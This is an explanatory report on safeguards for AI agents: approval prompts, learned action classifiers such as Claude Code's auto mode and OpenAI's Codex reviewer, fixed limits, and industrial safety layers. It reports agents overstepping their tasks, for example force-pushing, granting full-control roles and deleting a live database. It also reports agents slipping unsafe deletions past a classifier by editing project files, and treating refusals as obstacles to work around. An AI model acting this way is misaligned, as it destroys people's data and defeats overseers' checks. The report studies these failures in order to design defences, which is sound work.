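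Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40.3 percent for people who had to decide on everything. The cause is unclear because some of the later participants were not randomly assigned to their group and the conditions differed in more than the number of prompts. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

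The few remaining prompts should come before steps nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of something, sending data outside the company or making a payment. A mistake in a file with a saved earlier version takes a few minutes to fix, so it rarely justifies an interruption. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt state whether the user can undo the action and how.

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots check critical items well before reaching the runway, because interruptions become more likely as takeoff approaches. They also recommend repeating one or two of these checks just before takeoff if new information could have changed the correct setting. Similarly, a technician could approve an AI agent's deletion as part of the plan, while there is time to think about it. Immediately before the deletion, software could confirm that the target is still the one the technician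 approved, and request approval again if it has changed.

The prompt should also name what the person could lose. The developer whose agent ran `prisma migrate diff` on a live database would have been much less likely to approve the command by accident if the prompt had read "This will erase 22 tables in the live database, including users and reviews" instead of showing only the command. At the water utility, a request to restart a program could include a warning that pump readings will stop until it is running again.

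The description a person sees before approving an action needs to come from somewhere other than the model. If the agent at PocketOS misjudged what its deletion would affect, a warning it wrote would have repeated the mistake. A separate program could instead look up the target and list its contents, though this is difficult for a script whose effects depend on what it finds when it runs. Wu and colleagues also propose previews of an action's effects, but they leave open whether previews improve decisions or only make people more confident.

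Airlines learned to be wary of the answer "checked". Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots state the actual setting, because this is harder to say without looking. Some software has a similar safeguard, such as GitHub's requirement that users type a project's name before deleting it. Specific answers are not foolproof, since the Delta crew also gave a full and specific one. Typing a name would also become a reflex if people had to do it fifty times a day.

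Having a second person approve the most serious actions could help, because the user who approves an agent's actions is usually the one who gave it the task and wants it finished. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues required additional human review for high-risk changes. Experience in cockpits shows that a second person helps only if they check independently and are willing to object, as the two first officers on the 757 were not.

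### Where the comparison fails

Approving an AI agent's command differs from completing an aviation checklist because the approver often has no correct answer to compare the command with. Before a pilot reads out "flaps", the crew has already worked out the correct setting and only has to check that the indicator matches it. The same items come up on every flight, and the pilots have trained on that aircraft. Someone approving an agent's command may never have seen it before, and the agent may have chosen it because of something the approver has not read.

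Better wording can make an approval prompt more accurate, but it can't turn the prompt into a checklist, because the person still has to predict what the action will do and decide whether it is worth the risk. A pilot who hesitates can look at the indicator again, but investigating an unfamiliar command may take a technician half an hour, which makes it tempting to just click "allow".

Parts of the decision can still become a checklist. Before each deletion on the water utility's server, the technician could check the same four things: which machine this is, when the last backup finished, whether anyone has successfully restored data from that backup, and which programs have the files open. Each has a definite answer that someone can look up. The technician would still have to judge whether to delete the files, but would be less likely to get the facts wrong.

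Such a list would need a way to mark completed items. Degani and Wiener cite a nuclear industry estimate that people make an error on about one item in a hundred when a written list has no way to tick items off, and on about three in a thousand when it does. Software can keep that record and look up most of the answers, so the technician can focus on the questions that only a person who knows the plant can answer.

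## Automatic checks before an action runs

Software can also approve or block an action itself, using either a learned judge or a fixed limit. A learned judge is an AI model that reads each proposed action and decides whether it may run, like the classifier that blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers. A fixed limit is a rule, such as a maximum number of deletions per hour, that a person sets in advance and ordinary software applies the same way every time. Coding agents now rely heavily on learned judges, while US stockbrokers have had to use fixed limits since 2011.

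### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sends risky actions to a classifier instead of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed in November that this applied on every plan.

Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. Users can allow other commands to run immediately too, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every command starting with `python`.

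Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic explained in March that checking them would slow down routine coding, and that users can review them afterwards through version control.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reviews the same material and reasons through the case before deciding.

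The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the results its tools return. The agent's reasoning might mislead the classifier with a persuasive justification, such as a claim that the user approved the action earlier. Prompt injection usually arrives through tool results, so leaving them out keeps an attacker's text away from the classifier. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic tried including the reasoning and tool results, the classifier got worse at spotting overreach. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's actions, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

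A drawback of this design is that if the agent cancels a job called `abc123`, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

The classifier has more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, switching off logging and searching for credentials. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic says that by default the classifier trusts only the agent's working folder and the project's remote copies, so it blocks even a transfer to cloud storage owned by the user's company until someone lists that storage as trusted.

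When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program prompts the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

### The March 2026 error rates

A check can block a harmless action (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Anthropic measured false positives on its employees' ordinary tool calls, and false negatives on real cases of overreach and synthetic attempts to leak data.

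| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overreach allowed, of 52 real cases | Leaks allowed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% (850) | 6.6% (about 3) | 1.8% (18) |
| Both stages | 0.4% (40) | 17% (about 9) | 5.7% (57) |

The counts here come from multiplying out the published percentages. (No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6 percent, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

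The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot block one that the first stage did not flag. It avoided about 810 needless blocks but allowed five or six more cases of overreach and 39 more leaks. This is probably a good trade-off for most programmers, who would soon switch off a check that blocked one harmless action in twelve, but it looks worse for a server with irreplaceable data.

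Fifty-two cases are too few to give a precise miss rate. With nine misses, a standard 95 percent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent, and one miss more or fewer would move the rate by about two percentage points. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes). The agent then tries to force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history, and the classifier treats the request as permission even though the user never mentioned force-pushing. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

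People rarely spell out what a request covers, so a human judge would also struggle with some of these cases. Stating what the user has consented to can help a great deal. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt included such a statement, but did so in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios without it.

The limit on repeated blocks matters because an agent can try again. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass about 43 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the agent is supposed to try something safer after a block, but retries should still be limited when the judge misses about one dangerous action in six.

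### Vague requests and deliberate attacks

Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 128 requests, many of them deliberately vague. In one, the agent had to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs it was not supposed to touch. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81 percent.

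The classifier examined 91 of the unsafe actions and allowed 64. It never received the other 51, because the agent carried them out by editing files in the project folder. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the list of files instead. The simulated environment counted this as deleting the files. Most real projects would not, so the 81 percent probably overstates this part of the problem. But the gap would matter wherever a project file, such as a pump schedule, controls a live system.

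Ji and colleagues say their result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it examined, a far higher rate than on ordinary work. A learned classifier's error rate depends heavily on the cases it is given, so owners should not assume that a vendor's figure will apply to their own systems.

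Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the destination is public when the agent is about to send code elsewhere. Anthropic reported in August that, after such changes, the classifier missed 7 percent of synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, down from 12 percent. Anthropic also added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should refuse even if the user requests them. This resembles a fixed limit, but a model still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

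In another test described in the same announcement, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

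Anthropic's best evidence from real use is the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier, where the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3 percent with manual approval and 2.4 percent in auto mode. The sessions took place in May and June 2026, on accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

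These shares cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, so neither is the chance of harm in an ordinary session. That chance also depends on how often the system flags each kind of session, which Anthropic did not publish. If it flagged 1 percent of both kinds, serious harm would appear in at least 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. If it flagged 3 percent of auto mode sessions instead, the auto mode figure would rise to about 7, and auto mode would lose its advantage.

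A difference of that size is possible. Agents in auto mode work for longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to do something that looks suspicious, and an attempt that the classifier blocked might be flagged even though it did no harm. But agents also get more done in a longer session, so the harm per task could still be lower. The comparison is modest evidence that auto mode is safer, but it cannot show by how much.

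### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a fixed limit with review by a second AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs on the user's machine in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, with network access off by default. It can act freely inside the sandbox. When it needs to do something outside, such as contact a website, the second agent can decide in place of the user whether to allow it.

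OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives tool results, and it can look up missing facts. This gives it better evidence about what a command will affect, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have planted.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex ran 9,280 of them in the sandbox, where they needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

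The reviewer also caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach, though this is weak evidence of how it would compare with Anthropic's classifier on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could sometimes mislead it, and write that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning that it can assess situations no rule describes, but nobody can guarantee what it will decide.

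OpenAI's arrangement leaves few decisions to the reviewer model. But the reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, so it would not stop Codex from deleting the project's own files. For its own staff, OpenAI adds lists of websites that Codex may and may not contact, according to *Running Codex safely*.

### Harm that the command does not reveal

A learned judge that reads only the text of a command, like a person who does the same, may not be able to tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes files left over from building a program but can delete the source code, depending on instructions in a separate project file.

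The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files changed. An AI model then compares these changes with the user's request. If the model approves them, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of tasks with auto mode's check and in 6.9 percent when Caper replaced it. On a broader set of tasks the reduction was smaller, from 14.8 to 10.0 percent. The researchers developed Caper themselves. They also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's version might do better or worse.

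A trial run of a cleanup script on the water utility's server could show exactly which files the script would remove. A trial run would have been less useful at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database by sending a request to another company. The trial would have caused the deletion if it had network access, and otherwise would have shown only that the agent tried to contact the company.

### Fixed limits on stockbrokers' orders

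Software can enforce a fixed limit without interpreting the request. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), their controls must be designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a pre-set credit or capital limit. The controls must also be designed to reject orders outside a set range of price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

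The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these financial limits. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, so a customer who is about to reach the limit cannot raise it. Microsoft applies the same principle to its containers for AI agents.

The rule applies equally to orders from people and programs. If any electronic system helps to execute an order, the checks before the trade must also be automatic. Each firm, not the SEC, sets the amounts, based on matters such as the customer's finances and trading patterns, and must be able to justify them. The firm's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

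### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, a little over a year after the rule took effect, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

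Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, stopped sending orders when a counter showed that the customer's whole order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

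In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A technician updated seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When trading began on August 1, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

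Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account. Their monitoring tool sent no alarms, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

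The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes. At that average rate, a working limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders almost immediately, and a limit of $200 million would have stopped them within a minute and a half.

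Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before the market, such as one comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Knight's compliance review had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

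### What each kind of check can catch

A working limit would have stopped Knight's router even if nobody at the firm remembered Power Peg. The limit depends only on the amount, so an agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one. It can also catch harm that builds up from many ordinary actions. A learned judge checking Knight's orders one at a time might have approved them all, since each was a normal purchase or sale. At the water utility, a nightly cap of five gigabytes on deletions would stop a runaway cleanup even if a classifier had approved every file.

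However, the same cap would allow an agent to delete one small file that the utility cannot replace. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single request, and the false police tip was a single short message, so a limit on quantity would have stopped neither. A fixed ban on deleting storage would have protected PocketOS, but only if someone had thought to set it. An existing limit may also fail to cover some cases. Knight capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 that caused the trouble.

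Many prohibitions are also hard to express as fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined developers' instruction files for Claude Code in 481 public projects. Only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules identified in those files had an equivalent among the product's built-in controls, depending on how close a match was required. Software can block the command named in "Do not run rails credentials", but enforcing "Never commit secrets or tokens" requires something that can recognise a secret. Developers could enforce some of the remaining rules by adding a scanner or other code, which Yan did not count as built-in.

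A trained classifier can handle some cases that no rule covers, because it can compare an action with the user's request. In one case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because it went far beyond the request. A fixed ban on granting that role would sometimes block legitimate work, since granting it could be correct for a different request.

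An owner who uses both a fixed limit and a classifier can set the limit to allow for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses one in six cases of overreach, the water utility should cap nightly deletions at an amount it could restore from backup by morning, and deny the agent access to any file that can't be restored.

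## Independent safety layers in industry and what they require

Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Process plants avoid this by making the last limit a separate system with its own equipment, so it can still act when the main controls are wrong.

### Why a plant separates control from shutdown

The ordinary control system in a refinery or chemical plant reads temperatures, pressures and levels, and continuously adjusts pumps and valves to keep production efficient. A safety instrumented system is a separate, simple system that brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) gives the example of a safety instrumented system for a pressure vessel. The system consists of pressure sensors, a safety controller with an if-then rule,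 and a shutdown valve. If the pressure rises above the limit, the controller closes the valve.

The safety system's sensors, controller and valve should be separate from those of the ordinary control system, because a fault in the ordinary system is a common reason the safety system is needed. Suppose the ordinary pressure sensor sticks at a low reading, and the control system responds by letting in more gas. A safety system that used the same sensor would also register low pressure and do nothing. Sharing a valve or a computer creates the same weakness.

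The rule is simple so that engineers can test it thoroughly. It also doesn't depend on why the pressure rose, so it covers causes nobody thought of, including a bad setting from an AI.

A safety system can be out of order for a long time without anyone noticing, because the plant rarely needs it. Staff therefore carry out proof tests, simulating the dangerous condition and checking that the valve closes. In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England stuck while the tank was filling. An independent switch should have stopped the flow but failed. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, which the maintenance staff did not know. The petrol overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

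The reliability of a safety system depends largely on how often staff test it. Suppose a system develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, and staff test it every year and repair any fault they find. A fault can begin at any point in the year, so on average it goes undetected for six months. The system is therefore out of order for half a year in every 50, or 1 percent of the time. Testing every two years would double this to 2 percent.

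### Integrity levels and the hazard calculation

Engineers call that 1 percent the probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the safety system to act. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses this probability to define four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in hazardous events |
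|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A plant has a hazardous event when a demand occurs and the safety system fails to respond, so:

hazard frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

If the ordinary controls let the pressure get too high once every two years, the demand rate is 0.5 a year. With a probability of failure of 0.01, the hazard frequency is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or one hazardous event in 200 years.

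If the plant replaces its controller with an AI that is more efficient but causes four times as many demands, the hazard frequency rises to 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one event in 50 years, even though the safety system is unchanged. A plant with a safety layer therefore still needs a good controller. To get back to one event in 200 years, the plant would have to reduce the safety system's probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.0025. It could in principle do this by testing the system every three months instead of every year, but each test takes staff time and may interrupt production.

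The calculation is approximate. The ranges in the table apply to safety functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. Above that rate, IEC 61508 uses the number of dangerous failures per hour, so two demands a year would also change how engineers have to rate the system.

A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes demands and safety failures have separate causes. Suppose one demand in 20 comes from something that also disables the safety system. Even with the original 0.5 demands a year, the plant could then expect a hazardous event about every 34 years instead of every 200. Improving the safety system's own reliability would barely help, because the shared cause accounts for most of the failures.

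Attackers can deliberately create a shared cause of failure. In 2017, attackers installed the Triton malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. An AI agent with access to both the plant's control system and its safety controllers could defeat the safety layer in the same way, by mistake or because an attacker had hijacked the agent.

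### What the safety standards cover

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that Part 3 of the standard, which covers software, marks AI as "not recommended" above level 1 and neither recommends nor discourages it at level 1.

The entry, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", appears in a table of techniques for designing safety software. It covers AI that helps a safety system deal with faults, not AI that runs the plant outside the safety system. A developer can still use the technique after justifying it to the safety assessor. In 2022, two specialists at a German occupational safety institute wrote in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on the subject.

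A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is much more useful. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. The third case is the most relevant to agents.

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its effect on safety. The most sensitive uses put AI inside the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for instance by changing the demand rate. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because developers have separated the two well enough and controlled the AI's behaviour, for example with a sandbox.

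A sandbox on the computer may not be enough to reach level D. An agent that controls a pump can raise the pressure in the pipe that the safety controller protects, even if it has no access to the controller. The agent would then affect the demand rate, which seems to put it at level C.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. They have gaps for class II, but developers can make up for these with extra methods. For class III, nobody yet knows which methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. A general-purpose language model would probably be in class III, so a plant that let one change the demand rate would have no accepted way to show that this was safe. The German specialists criticise the classes for depending only on whether standards apply, not on features of the technology. This is fair, because a technology could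 change class when a committee publishes a new standard.

IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Conventional safety arguments rely on showing that a system behaves predictably in everything it does. Developers build AI from data, so they need other arguments.

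New standards are close but not yet in force. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists the general part as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected date of early 2027. The draft scope in BSI's entry for the same standard includes class I software, and class II if developers also follow ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of requirements that builds on TR 5469. The general part mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs such software, but BSI's entry for the software part includes all three classes in its scope.

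TS 22440 is also unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, says the first part will include requirements for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that the comment period for the third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April. For now, plant operators have guidance on putting a safety layer around an AI, but no finished international standard.

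### Simplex: handing control to a simpler controller

A safety instrumented system usually stops the process, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, instead keeps the process running by switching to a simpler controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the design as having an unverified high-performance controller, a simple, verifiable backup, and a monitor that switches between them.

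Two copies of the same controller would protect against a broken computer but not against a design error, because both copies would make the same mistake. The backup in a Simplex design therefore works differently from the main controller. It can also be much less capable because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, it only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight controls used new software while the backup followed the well-tested control laws of the older 747.

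The monitor has to switch to the backup before the system reaches the limit, because the backup needs time to work. Suppose a tank at the water utility overflows at 5 metres, and the level can rise by 2 centimetres a minute. The backup controller takes five minutes to close the inlet valve, so the level could rise another 10 centimetres after the switch. The monitor checks the level once a minute, which could add 2 centimetres, and the sensor may read 3 centimetres too low. The monitor therefore has to switch when the reading reaches 4.85 metres. If it waited until the reading was 4.95 metres, the tank could overflow before the valve closed.

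The main controller, which could be an AI, can take any action while the water level is below 4.85 metres. This limit depends on how good the backup is. If the valve took 20 minutes to close, the monitor would have to switch to the backup at 4.55 metres, and the utility would lose some of the tank's capacity.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this restriction for mobile robots. Its method uses several backup controllers and calculates, while the robot is moving, the conditions from which each one can recover. This gives the main controller more freedom than a single worst-case limit would allow. In their tests, the system remained safe when the researchers introduced faults, including with a main controller that had learned by imitation.

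Simplex works well for tanks and robots because they approach danger gradually and engineers can calculate how fast. A file or database, by contrast, is intact until the moment an agent deletes it, so it has no threshold like 4.85 metres at which a monitor could take over. A safety layer on a server has to refuse the command itself or limit how much each command can destroy.

### Language models that adjust a controller or replace it

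Engineers have begun to connect language models to physical equipment, and safety depends heavily on where they put the model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this work and finds that formal guarantees get weaker as the model gets closer to the fast control loop, the cycle in which a controller reads its sensors and adjusts the equipment.

Guarantees are strongest when a model only helps write a controller, because engineers can verify the finished program before it runs. If a model is used while the plant is running, the main choice is whether it adjusts a certified controller or controls the equipment directly. At the water utility, for example, a certified controller might keep the tank at a target level by changing the pump's speed every second. A language model could read the weather forecast and change the target once an hour, or it could set the pump's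 speed itself.

| | Model adjusts a certified controller | Model controls directly |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sets | Targets, limits or operating mode | The action itself, such as pump speed |
| How often it must respond | Every few seconds or minutes | As fast as the process changes |
| If the model does not respond | The controller keeps the last setting | The equipment gets no new instruction |
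| Guarantee that remains | Stability of the controller, under stated conditions | Little or none without an outside safety filter |

Du and Chan explain mathematically why the first arrangement is safer. Let *δ* be the difference between the setting the model chose and the best one. If the controller's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the setting, the model's error can change the output by at most *L* × |*δ*|. For example, if each metre of error in the target changes the pump's speed by at most 50 percentage points, an error of 0.2 metres changes it by at most 10 points. If the controller is also stable enough that small disturbances cause only small deviations, the water level will stay close to where it should be.

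This reasoning only works if the model's error has a limit, and a language model can confidently return any number. Du and Chan call their result a design template rather than a theorem, and say the field's central open problem is the widespread lack of stability proofs. A simple range check can limit the error. If software rejects every target outside 2 to 4 metres, and the best target lies in that range, the error cannot exceed 2 metres.

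A certified controller can be stable and still unsafe, because it will hold the chlorine level steadily at a harmful target if a model gives it one. The range check therefore has to reflect what is safe for people, and the model must not be able to change it. A model that configures many controllers can also misdirect them all at once with one bad setting.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough check for process plants. When something breaks, the model proposes a recovery action, and a separate validator accepts or rejects it. If the validator rejects the action, the model receives the reason and can try again a fixed number of times. If those attempts also fail, a conventional fallback designed by engineers takes control.

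The validator can check a proposal against a list of the plant's equipment and permitted states, which is fast and catches invented component names. But this check would accept a temperature target within the permitted range that the plant can't reach because its cooling is already at maximum. To catch this, the validator has to run the proposal in a simulation of the plant, which takes longer and allows fewer attempts.

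Vyas and colleagues insist that the model never gets authority to execute anything and stays subordinate to the plant's existing safety systems. They provide two simulated plants for testing such designs but report no performance figures, so their paper is better evidence of how to build these systems than of how well they work. Misra and colleagues apply the same separation to testing advice in ADMITBench, but they say their evaluator lacks the formal guarantees of a Simplex design.

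Direct control has been tried mostly in experiments or where mistakes take effect slowly. Du and Chan cite a study in which versions of GPT-4o controlled the climate of a greenhouse with live plants. Du and Chan conclude that language models are capable of direct control, but unevenly, and that it is rarely the better choice.

An agent that runs commands on a server is much closer to direct control, because it writes each action itself. For routine work, an owner can often move it into the safer arrangement. On the water utility's server, a fixed script could delete old logs every night, and the agent could change only how many days of logs the script keeps. If the script rejects any number below 30, a bad decision by the agent might leave the disk too full, but the agent could not delete last week's records.

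### MCAS: a safety function with too much authority

Adding an automatic safety function can also create a new danger. The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

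On October 29, 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when a second measurement, of the forces on the aircraft, also showed a steep manoeuvre. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the second condition. MCAS could also act again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, so its effects could add up until the pilots were unable to hold the nose up with the control column.

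Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds, but it had left MCAS out of their manual. The redesigned software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the column.

Process plants often use three sensors and require two to agree before shutting down, so one faulty sensor cannot stop the plant by itself or prevent a necessary shutdown. Unlike aircraft in flight, plants can usually stop safely. The more dangerous it is for a safety function to act at the wrong time, the more evidence it should need before acting and the less it should be able to do.

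The CrowdStrike failure was a similar case on ordinary computers, since a product meant to protect them had enough authority to crash them. For an agent's server, this favours safety functions that can only block actions. If a lock wrongly blocks a deletion, the files stay as they were and a person can sort it out later. But a monitor that shuts down the pump-readings program when it detects suspicious activity could cause the data loss it was meant to prevent.

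### Deletion locks, quotas and rate limits

Operating systems and cloud services already include safety functions that block certain actions. On Linux, an administrator can make a file immutable with the command `chattr +i`. The kernel then prevents anyone, even root, from changing or deleting the file. Ordinary permissions are weaker, since an account that can write to a directory can delete a read-only file in it. The water utility could lock each month's pump readings after the month ends.

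But root can also remove the lock with `chattr -i`, so the lock is independent of the agent only if the agent doesn't have root rights. Cloud services have the same weakness. Many offer deletion protection for databases, but an agent with a broad enough token can switch it off and then delete the database. The protection would still stop an agent that had picked the wrong database by mistake, but it would be much less useful against one that treats a refusal as an obstacle to work around, as several Claude models did in the cases Anthropic disclosed. Amazon's storage service has a stricter option, Object Lock's compliance mode, which prevents even the account's owner from deleting a protected file before a set date.

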